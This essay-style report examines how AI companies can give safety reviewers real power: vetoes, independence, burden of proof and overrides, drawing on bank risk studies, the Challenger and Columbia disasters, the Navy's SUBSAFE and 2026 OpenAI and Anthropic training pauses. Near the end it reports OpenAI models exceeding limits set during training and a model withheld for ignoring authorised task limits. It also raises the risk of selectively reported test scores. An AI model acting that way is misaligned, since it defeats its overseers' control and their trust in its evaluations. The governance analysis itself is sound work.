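Berg sees risk managers this way and compares them with the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. He says the devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and the Church rarely rejected a candidate, but the advocate's presence was enough to make the other side behave properly. Berg's mortgage figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The fall in defaults could come from the refusals, from loan officers bringing better applications, or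 from both. If the applications improved, even fewer of the refused borrowers would have defaulted than the earlier calculation suggests.

This kind of preparation is one reason the number of stops is a poor measure of influence. Without it, a single reviewer in the example stops four of the five dangerous releases and passes one. If the prospect of review leads teams to fix or abandon three of the five, the reviewer on average stops 1.6 of the remaining two and passes 0.4. The company is safer even though the reviewer stops fewer releases. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that a count of how often a boss overrules subordinates has to allow for proposals that subordinates never made because they expected to be overruled.

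Teams may drop safe projects for the same reason. These are wrongful holds too, but nobody records them because the teams never submitted the work. A company that counted only formal refusals would underestimate both the good and the harm its veto does. It could learn more by asking teams what they changed or abandoned before a review, although people may exaggerate how promising an abandoned project was.

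People can also prepare for a veto by making the evidence look better. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied lending in which a computed rating settled the decision and loan officers had incentives based on loan volume. When a loan missed the cut-off, officers increasingly re-entered the data until the loan passed. Loans that needed more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that the officers were manipulating the figures rather than correcting honest errors. According to *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, a summary of the research, the practice was widespread and reduced return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers with poor results did it more towards the end of the year.

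OpenAI's preset test scores could create a similar temptation. A team that wants to stay below one of these scores could repeat a test under slightly different conditions and report only the lowest result. Berg's mortgage study dealt with a similar problem by using the first figures the loan officer had entered. An AI company could keep the results of every attempt, including the first, and give them all to the reviewer.

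People prepare for a safety review, honestly or not, only if they think a refusal would hold. A team that expects the chief executive to override the safety reviewer has little reason to change its plans. An advisory group with no formal right to stop anything can influence plans much as a veto would if the chief executive nearly always accepts its recommendations.

### Who would get the job

In the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash proposed that OpenAI give vetoes to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team. A commenter replied that a veto would affect who got these roles, because the company might accept a perceptive, independent critic as an adviser but prefer someone more agreeable once the role carried the power to stop a launch. The commenter argued that someone who spots problems and must persuade others is better than someone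 with a veto who spots none.

The objection is logically sound, but it holds only if the replacement is a fairly large step down in ability from the adviser. An adviser who spots 80% of dangerous releases and persuades management three quarters of the time stops 60% of them. A less capable replacement with a final veto would do worse only if they stopped fewer than 60%. If management listened to the adviser only a quarter of the time, that threshold would fall to 20%. The objection is therefore strongest where advisers are already persuasive, which is also where a veto would add least.

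The closest evidence comes from central banks, whose governors can deny a government the low interest rates it wants. Since the 1980s, many countries have passed laws to protect governors from political interference. For *(In)dependent Central Banks* (2025), Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues collected data on 317 governor appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They rated each new governor's independence from the government, using biographies, press coverage and the opinions of 262 economists.

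They found no sign that the reforms led to more independent appointments. Where the central bank also controlled monetary policy, laws protecting the governor went together with more political appointments. The researchers suggest that governments may have used the choice of governor to try to recover the control they had given up in law.

The choice of governor also seems to matter. Ioannidou and colleagues associate a one standard deviation increase in a governor's independence with inflation that is 0.46 percentage points lower. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) studied 132 changes of governor in 28 economies and found that inflation was higher and more volatile under politically motivated appointees. But Ioannidou and colleagues caution that high inflation may instead lead governments to choose loyal governors.

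These findings support the claim that a post with more power may go to a more compliant person, but they do not show that withholding the power would be better. Ioannidou and colleagues leave open how independent a central bank should be, and a loyal governor with legal protection may still resist more than an unprotected one. The comparison with AI companies is also imperfect. A government cannot easily reverse a law on central banks, so it has a strong reason to control the appointment. A chief executive who can override a veto has less reason to appoint someone compliant, so the selection problem should be worst when the veto is final.

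The board could appoint the person with the veto, so that the chief executive cannot choose someone agreeable. The evidence for this is mixed. The central bank reforms included rules on the appointment, term and dismissal of governors, but these had no discernible link to more independent appointments. Political appointments were less of a problem when governments faced outside pressure, such as when they were trying to join the European Union or had a support programme from the International Monetary Fund. This suggests that a formal right of appointment may not be enough, and that a board would also need its own reason to want an independent reviewer.

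Several people could also share the power to appoint reviewers. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows in theory that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A chief executive who picks every reviewer might choose excellent ones, but a successor with poor judgement could fill every post badly. If several people made the appointments, one bad choice would do less damage, because the other reviewers could still use their vetoes even if one approved everything. This argument is theoretical and has not been tested directly in AI companies.

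Another option is to keep the perceptive critic as an adviser and give the veto to someone else. The adviser could investigate and put the findings on record, and the person with the veto would have to ignore a specific warning to approve. A veto might also attract better candidates, because capable people may not want a job in which others can disregard their work. Both ideas are plausible, but the central bank studies don't test either one.

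The bank in Berg's study offers some evidence that companies sometimes give a veto to people who will use it. Its risk managers refused about a fifth of the applications they saw, and defaults fell. However, the bank kept all its mortgages on its own books, so it lost money when borrowers defaulted and had good reason to hire people who would refuse bad loans. An AI company bears only part of the harm from a wrongful release, so its executives may have less reason to appoint someone who would block one.

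## Independence: reporting line, budget and appointment

A chief executive who wants agreeable advice can appoint someone agreeable, or appoint a stubborn critic and then halve their staff or exclude them from important meetings. A risk function is independent to the extent that the people it challenges cannot do these things to it. That depends on who its head reports to, who sets its budget, who can appoint and dismiss its head, and who controls its access to information.

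### Four ways to lose independence

The head of risk could report to the executive in charge of the work under review, to the chief executive, or to the board. US rules require the chief risk officers of large banks to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*. Reporting to the chief executive keeps the officer close to daily decisions, and reporting to the committee lets them take a disagreement with the chief executive to the board. A chief executive can weaken the officer's link to the committee without formally changing it, for instance by attending every meeting between them or asking to approve the officer's papers first.

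A head of risk who has a secure post and reports directly to the board may still have too few staff to check the company's work properly. In an AI company, the budget also has to cover computing power, because testing a large model takes the same scarce processors as training one. The function can weaken even without a budget cut. If the research department doubles in size and the safety team stays the same, each reviewer has twice as much to review.

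Who can appoint and dismiss a risk officer affects how safely the officer can report bad news. The Swiss financial regulator makes a bank's governing body responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer, and for ensuring that the bank has enough staff (FINMA, 2017). This stops the chief executive from dismissing the officer alone. But the chief executive might still be able to move the officer's best analysts to other departments, or shift most of the officer's duties to someone else in a reorganisation.

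A safety team can lose access to information more easily than its budget, its head or its seat at the board, because nobody has to announce the change. Researchers can discuss an awkward test result in a private channel, or give the team a summary instead of the logs. The team keeps the other three but raises fewer objections because it knows less.

### Banks in the financial crisis

Banks provide the best evidence on whether these arrangements matter, because many had chief risk officers before the 2007–2009 financial crisis and published details about them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was.

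Four of the facts were whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average one.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method.

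Outside the crisis years, higher scores were associated with higher profits but had no clear link to share returns. Shareholders may therefore see little reason to value a strong risk function until something goes wrong.

The index measures the officer's status more than their independence. It leaves out their reporting line, their budget and who could dismiss them. Ellul and Yerramilli also separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with higher relative pay for the officer. When they followed the same banks over time, neither measure alone had a clear link to tail risk. A company could not use these results to decide which part of its risk function to strengthen first.

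Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 US banks and could establish the chief risk officer's reporting line for 85 of the larger ones. Between July 2007 and December 2008, the average bank in the full sample lost 38% of its share value. They compared banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive with banks that had neither reporting line, adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics. Returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board, and 28 to 37 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

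These differences are very large, but only seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result. Whether the officer sat on the executive board made no clear difference to share returns. Having a risk committee did not help by itself either, though banks whose committees met more often did better.

### Cause and effect

Neither study proves that a stronger risk function caused the better results. A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also give its risk officer more standing. Causation could also run the other way, since a bank might strengthen its risk function after losing a lot of money. Aebi and colleagues used information from 2006, so the crisis could not have caused the arrangements they measured. But they could not rule out that some other difference between the banks, such as their culture, explained the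 results.

Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that culture matters. The American banks hit hardest by the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. This looks like a lasting difference in how banks do business.

To deal with this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks. In a second test, they used only the part of a bank's score that they could predict from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own appetite for risk should have little effect on what its peers did. In both tests, higher scores were still linked to lower tail risk. The second test is reliable only if banks of similar size did not also change in some other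 relevant way. Such a change is hard to rule out, because a 1999 law loosened the restrictions on what banks could do.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US bank holding companies with over $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with over $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, compared changes in risk at banks that had to adopt these arrangements with changes at banks that did not. It found no evidence that either the committee or the officer affected risk. An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed, so something other than the committees and officers may have reduced it.

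The result is weaker for risk officers than for committees. One of the two methods compares banks just above and just below a threshold, and Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) could not use it for risk officers because too few banks had assets near $50 billion. The law may also have changed little at the largest banks, since every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample already had a chief risk officer by 2008.

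*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that risk officers may have made matters worse. It examined why banks bought more new and untested derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, after appointing chief risk officers. The paper suggests that the officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk and saw derivatives as a way to do it. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that the officers had "rebranded themselves" and tried to shrink the safety margins that banks kept. Other managers may also have become less careful because the bank now had someone in charge of risk.

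These findings conflict less than they seem to. Dodd-Frank forced banks to create a post, while Ellul and Yerramilli also measured how much standing its holder had. A bank can obey the law by appointing someone whom nobody needs to listen to, or someone who shares the traders' aims. Creating the post therefore probably does little by itself. Giving its holder more standing may help, but the evidence for this is correlational, and a bank's culture could partly explain it.

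Losses are also an unreliable measure of how well a risk function works. Stulz (2022), in *Risk Management Failures*, argues that a decision can lose money and still have been reasonable when the company made it. According to *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, a 2015 review, a bank's governing bodies largely choose how much risk to take, and the risk function measures and monitors it. A bank that knowingly took a large risk and lost may therefore have had an excellent risk function. However, Stulz counts a failure to communicate an assessment as a failure of risk management, even if the assessment was right.

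### When an independent reviewer still fails

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, modelled how a risk manager can influence a trader, and when the risk manager loses that influence. The trader chooses between a riskier asset and a safer one. Only one will succeed, and both she and the risk manager see a signal about which. She earns more if she chooses the riskier asset and it succeeds than if she chooses the safer one and it succeeds, and she loses nothing if her choice fails. After she chooses, the risk manager can approve or refuse the purchase.

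The interesting case is when the signal favours the safer asset. Let q be the probability that the signal is right. The trader gains g₁ if the riskier asset succeeds and g₂ if the safer one does, while the risk manager gains h₁ or h₂. Approval has a cost for the risk manager, because it uses capital that other traders could have used. He approves when his expected gain exceeds this cost, and F(x) is the probability that the cost is below x. The trader follows the signal if

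q × F(q × h₂) × g₂ > (1 − q) × F((1 − q) × h₁) × g₁.

The left side is her expected gain from the safer asset, and the right side is her expected gain from the riskier one. Each is the product of the chance that the asset succeeds, the chance that the risk manager approves it, and her reward. He influences her choice because she knows he is less likely to approve an asset that will probably fail.

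The table shows the highest ratio of g₁ to g₂ at which the trader still follows the signal, in the simple case where the cost of approval is equally likely to be any value between zero and some maximum.

| Reviewer | Signal right 70% of the time | Signal right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| Gains equally from either asset | 5.44 | 2.25 |
| Gains twice as much from the riskier asset | 2.72 | 1.13 |

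Suppose the trader earns four times as much when the riskier asset succeeds. She ignores a 70% signal if nobody reviews her choice, but follows it if the reviewer is independent. If the reviewer also gains more from the riskier asset, the trader ignores the signal again. When the signal is weak, such a reviewer is worse than none, because he is more likely to approve the wrong asset than the right one.

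Independence can fail even if the reviewer's own pay is neutral. Landier and colleagues also consider a trader who can offer the risk manager something in return for approval, such as a lucrative job on the trading side. Suppose the trader gains 4.8 from the riskier asset and 1.2 from the safer one, while the manager gains 0.8 from either and has a cost of approval between 0 and 1. If a signal that is right 70% of the time favours the safer asset, the trader's expected gain is 0.47 from proposing that asset and 0.35 from proposing the riskier one. But if she can promise the manager a job worth 0.6 to him, at the same cost to her, the chance that he approves the riskier asset rises from 24% to 84%. Her expected gain from that asset rises to 0.71, so she picks it.

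The bank can counter this bias by making it more expensive to approve investments that go against the signal. In the version of the model without job offers, a large enough charge always works. Landier and colleagues warn that in practice the charge may be too small when markets underestimate risk, and that it helps less when the signal is weak. They cite the Swiss bank UBS, which passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting for how each used the money.

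### The dismissal at HBOS

At HBOS, a British bank, a risk officer could speak to the board but could not count on keeping his job. Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged to form HBOS in 2001. The bank nearly collapsed in 2008 and survived through a takeover by Lloyds TSB and a government rescue.

James Crosby, the chief executive of HBOS, dismissed Paul Moore, the bank's head of group regulatory risk, in late 2004. In February 2009, Moore told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He believed he lost his job for doing so. By his account, Crosby replaced him with a sales executive who had never worked in risk management.

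Crosby rejected the allegations but resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, when they became public. HBOS had earlier hired the accountancy firm KPMG to investigate Moore's claims, and KPMG did not uphold them. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor.

In its April 2013 report on HBOS, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee from both houses of the UK parliament, considered the bank's risk function a serious weakness. Group risk staff had lower status than the divisions they oversaw. Successive group risk directors lacked experience in risk management and knew that their best chances of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. This could affect how hard they challenged the divisions even if nobody offered them a job in return for approval, as happens in Landier and colleagues' model. A joint report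 by the UK's two financial regulators in 2015 also criticised the board for failing to balance risk against return.

These reports support Moore's description of the bank, but they do not establish why Crosby dismissed him. It is also unclear whether Moore would have saved HBOS if he had stayed. Much of his work concerned regulatory compliance and how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, while most of the ruinous losses came from corporate lending, overseas business and the treasury division. He may have been right about the culture without identifying the loans that brought the bank down.

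### The three lines under attack

In its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (June 2013), the commission also criticised the three lines model itself, concluding that it had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had become blurred, that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit had lacked the status to challenge the people making money, and that much of the system had become box-ticking.

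Critics say the three lines of defence model blurs responsibility, which is a problem because the model is meant to stop people from assuming that someone else will deal with a risk. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which trains and advises financial supervisors, added that the second line often lacked both independence and expertise. They proposed treating external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line. This might bring in more independent people, but it would also give everyone else another group to rely on.

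Defenders of the model can reply that the banks applied it badly. The model does not require companies to give risk staff low status, and abolishing the second line would not make traders more careful. The commission itself wanted to strengthen the chief risk officer, and recommended that a bank should need its non-executive directors' agreement to dismiss one. These points fairly defend the idea that someone should challenge the people who take risks. But the model had an important gap if so many banks could adopt it without giving those challengers any power.

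The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the three lines of defence model in July 2020 and dropped the word "defence" from its name. The new version describes roles instead of departments. It treats the first and second lines as parts of management, which a company may keep separate or combine, and reserves full independence from management for internal audit. This is closer to how companies work, and it suits AI safety teams that both build safeguards and test them. It is also less demanding, so a chief executive who puts the head of safety under the head of research could say that the revised model allows it.

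### When the reviewers helped build the system

A bank's risk manager can judge a mortgage without ever having sold one, but many of the people at an AI company who can judge a new model helped to train it or have worked for years with those who did. They chose some of the methods whose safety is in question and may find reassuring evidence about those methods easier to believe. They may also hold shares that gain value from a successful release.

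Excluding researchers from the risk function would make it more independent but less informed, and so more likely to defer to them, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. A better compromise is to separate people by project. Researchers who worked on a model would explain it and answer questions, while experienced researchers from other projects would repeat the most important tests and judge the risk. A small company might not have enough spare experts to do this for every model.

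Risk reviewers' careers also need protection. A researcher who joins the risk function for two years might then want to return to research. If that depends on a manager whose model they refused to approve, the manager has little reason to offer them a job. The company could guarantee the researcher a post elsewhere, or leave the decision to someone with no stake in the reviewed models. The renewable one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group give less protection than either arrangement.

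The quality of the evidence may matter more in AI companies than it did in banks. Lenders have records of how millions of earlier loans turned out, while a safety team may be testing for a danger that has never occurred. In the trader example, an independent reviewer was enough to keep the trader honest when the signal was right 70% of the time, but not when it was right 60%. If AI tests are closer to the weaker signal, better tests could do more for safety than changing who the head of risk reports to.

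The usefulness of a reporting line to the board also depends on whether the directors understand what they are told. Bank directors with experience in finance can question a risk officer's figures. AI company directors who cannot follow a dispute about test results may side with whoever explains it more confidently, and the chief executive usually has more practice at persuading them.

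## Stops, waivers and overrides

A head of safety with a secure post and direct access to the board can still lose a dispute because of the rules for handling it. Suppose she objects on a Friday to a training run due to start on Monday, and the chief executive is travelling. If the run needs her approval, it waits, but if it can start unless someone blocks it, the researchers begin on Monday while the argument continues, even though her evidence is the same.

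### When nobody has decided

A company's default can be to hold work until someone approves it or to let it run until someone blocks it. The choice matters most when reviewers are busy. Suppose researchers propose 50 changes a week and the safety team can review 40. If every change needs approval, the queue grows by ten a week, and after ten weeks a new proposal waits two and a half weeks. If changes go ahead unless the team objects, ten a week go ahead unreviewed.

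A review deadline limits the delay, but the company also has to specify what happens if the team misses it. Automatic approval means researchers can get work through by submitting more than the team can read, while automatic refusal means the team can stop work without giving a reason. A better rule would send an overdue case to someone more senior, who has to decide by a fixed date.

The best default depends on how much damage a pause would do and whether the company could undo any harm from continuing the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes one kind of emergency in which the company pauses by default. When the company's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is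 false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, doubt leads to a stop without anyone first having to persuade an executive. Following the rule also disrupts fairly little, since a paused run can usually resume. The monitoring is a bigger burden, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The August post does not specify who can end a pause, or what happens if the teams disagree.

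### The eve of the Challenger launch

The burden of proof determines whether a company releases a model when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a wrongful release is R times as bad as a wrongful hold, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected harm is pR from releasing the model and 1 − p from holding it, so the company should hold it whenever p is above 1/(1 + R). If R is 99, the threshold is 1%. But if safety staff have to show that the model is probably dangerous, the threshold is in effect 50%. The company would then release a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, even though it should hold that model by its own estimate of the stakes.

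The burden of proof can shift during a single meeting. On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the forecast cold would stop rubber rings from sealing the joints between the rockets' segments. In a teleconference with NASA managers, the company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest its seals had been on any earlier flight.

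The NASA managers objected to the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another manager said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and a senior executive told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

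Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. In earlier reviews, they had needed to show that launching was safe. The formal rules had not changed, and Thiokol could still have stopped the launch by maintaining its refusal, but its executives had accepted a much higher standard of proof for refusing.

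The engineers could not meet that standard in one evening. Their charts showed damaged seals on the coldest flight but also on a warm one, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. The commission later included the flights without damage and found a clearer pattern. The seals had heat damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder launch. NASA's managers had no evidence that the seals worked in much colder conditions than on any previous flight, and they would have needed it if they had carried the burden of proof.

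The commission also found that the senior officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the dispute. A company therefore needs a rule that the person making the final decision must be told of any unresolved or withdrawn objection. Otherwise, lower-level managers can settle a dispute by pressing the objectors until they give in.

### Who may waive a requirement

After a flight in April 1985 badly damaged a seal, NASA placed a constraint on further launches, so no shuttle could fly until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. Mulloy, who was also responsible for getting the boosters ready on time, waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The commission found that nothing required managers above him to consider these waivers.

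Waivers are still useful, because nobody can write requirements that fit every future case. Without them, a company would have to stop harmless work or would encourage staff to break rules quietly. But a requirement has no effect if a manager waives it every time. A waiver should therefore cover a particular piece of work, give a reason and expire, and the person who grants it should not benefit from the time it saves.

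NASA had not solved this problem by February 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that more than 3,000 waivers were in force for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and that over a third of them had gone unreviewed for ten years. The burden of proof had also shifted again. During the flight, engineers worried about foam that had hit the wing at launch had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures needed to assess it.

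The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager who wanted to reduce a safety margin to save time would have to persuade someone who gained nothing from the time saved. Strengthening the existing safety office would probably have done less, since its staff had lost much of their influence.

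NASA's first version followed the recommendation fairly closely. The chief engineer became the technical authority and delegated that power to individual engineers, each of whom controlled the standards and waivers for a particular system or technical field. Michael Griffin, who took over NASA in 2005, moved most of this authority into the engineering departments of the agency's field centres. Engineers there were closer to the work and probably knew more about it. But the centres depend on the programmes for much of their work, so the separation was weaker than the board had wanted.

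NASA's later rules allow a significant remaining safety risk only if the technical authority agrees that it is acceptable and the programme manager accepts responsibility for it. If people's lives are at stake, those taking the risk, such as the astronauts, also have to consent. An AI company could copy the first two conditions, but it could not get consent from everyone a released model might harm.

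The later rules also weaken the stop. If the manager and the technical authority disagree, the dispute goes to the next level of management. NASA prefers to settle it before work proceeds, but the manager may go ahead in the meantime if he or she thinks this is best for the programme, provided senior officials know. This may be reasonable for a design that engineers can still change, but it would make little sense for the release of an AI model, because users could do harm before anyone settled the dispute.

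### Restarting, and overriding on the record

The Columbia board listed 15 changes that NASA should make before it flew again. NASA asked an outside panel, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to judge whether it had made them. In 2005, the panel found that NASA had not fully made three of them, including the one meant to prevent foam from breaking off. The panel had no power over the launch, and NASA flew the shuttle Discovery in July. A large piece of foam came off and missed the shuttle, and NASA grounded the fleet for another year.

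A restart needs as much care as a stop, because by then people have been waiting and the company can calculate what the delay has cost. NASA had an outside check and published conditions for restarting, so anyone could see that it was launching without having met them all, but the conditions did not bind the people who decided whether to launch.

Before the next flight, at a review in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching until engineers had redesigned another part of the fuel tank's foam. Griffin overrode them and decided to launch. He argued that the risk was mainly to the shuttle, because if foam damaged it, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station. He also argued that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. The two officials recorded their objections and did not appeal. The shuttle returned safely in July.

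Griffin's override was handled much better than the Challenger decision, though one safe flight does not prove that he was right. He knew about the objections, answered them and put his name to the decision. If the shuttle had been lost, investigators would have known who had accepted the risk and why. An override at an AI company should leave the same record, written before anyone knows the outcome. It should state the objection in the objectors' own words, so that the person overruling them cannot understate it.

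### The submarine programme

The Columbia board drew on SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. SUBSAFE covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it recover from flooding.

The submarine programme divides authority three ways. A programme manager is responsible for building or repairing each submarine on time and within budget. A technical authority sets the requirements and decides which departures from them are acceptable. A separate safety and quality office checks that the work and the records meet the requirements.

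Suppose that a month before a submarine is due, the shipyard finds a pipe joint that does not meet its specification. The programme manager wants to accept the joint as it is. The technical authority decides whether that is safe, and might allow only a repair or a replacement. The manager can choose the cheaper of the two, but nothing else. The quality office then checks the evidence that the shipyard did the work properly. Without that evidence, the Navy does not certify the submarine, even if everyone believes the joint is sound.

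SUBSAFE holds work until someone proves it meets the requirements, and keeps schedule pressure out of decisions about what is safe. A SUBSAFE manager who disagrees with the technical authority has to wait or choose an option the authority accepts, whereas a NASA manager could proceed at his own risk while a dispute continued.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarine design, training and operations also improved over those decades, so the fall in losses cannot all be due to SUBSAFE.

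SUBSAFE also depends on people reporting evidence honestly. In 2021, a metallurgist at a foundry that supplied steel for submarine hulls pleaded guilty to fraud after falsifying strength test results for decades. The Navy's separation of roles did not expose her for most of that time because the inspectors read the same false records. An AI company that relies on test summaries would have the same weakness.

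The Navy's engineers also know a great deal about how steel and pipes fail, so a technical authority can write a requirement and check whether a part meets it. AI developers agree much less about which test results would show that a model is safe. AI companies could still copy the Navy's division of roles, but their technical authority would make many more decisions by judgement, and managers would find its refusals easier to dispute.

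### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its models went beyond the limits it had set for them during training and testing. In July, it stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

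OpenAI gave the criterion in general terms, saying that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The post is written on behalf of the company and doesn't name anyone who ordered the pause.

The restart was more gradual than the stop. OpenAI examined each type of work separately and let it resume once it met the new controls. It moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, which is sensible because research that might fix the problem does not have to wait for the riskiest training run. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. In the August post, OpenAI had promised "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

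OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again in September. It is less clear when this pause ended, and companies have less reason to explain why they resumed than to announce that they stopped. IT之家 reported that the pause lasted 11 days, but Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report on OpenAI's 30 November statement, described it as unclear whether the pause was still in force.

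OpenAI wants the safety documentation it proposed in September to become a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would also apply the idea during training. If a run could not continue without such an argument, researchers would have to show that continuing was acceptably safe, and the run would stop if their argument was unfinished.

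According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's proposed guidelines also include recorded dissents, in which staff imagine how a run could go wrong, and approvals by senior leaders such as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If each of them had to approve, the head of safety could veto training, whereas the Preparedness Framework gives that person no veto over release. thezvi would add the board and some technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the vetoes.

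These were guidelines, and OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said its new requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and a lack of access is easier to check than a promise to train them safely.

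### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September was separate from the training pause. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that the model was not among those affected by the pause. Saachi Jain said the model's conduct in internal tests "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

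The model persisted better than its predecessors when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and keeping to the authorised task, since a model that never gives up may also ignore a limit. OpenAI therefore seems to have judged the model as a product for its users. None of Jain's reasons depended on the model reaching a danger threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

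Jain explained the decision publicly, but OpenAI did not say whether she made it, recommended it or only announced it, and did not publish its cost. The loss may have been modest, because GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier and OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. If so, it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would withhold a model that customers wanted if its safety staff feared it.

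The most useful missing fact is when OpenAI set the required scores. If it set them before testing, the model failed a fixed standard. If leaders saw the results and then decided they were not good enough, they used their discretion. Either could explain the hold, but leaders using their discretion could just as easily have accepted the same results when competition was stronger.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

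Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November that was not prompted by a comparable incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he attributes the decision to "we" and says Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He does not say in that passage who made the decision or what the standard was.

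Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is not a reliable measure of what investors thought about the delay.

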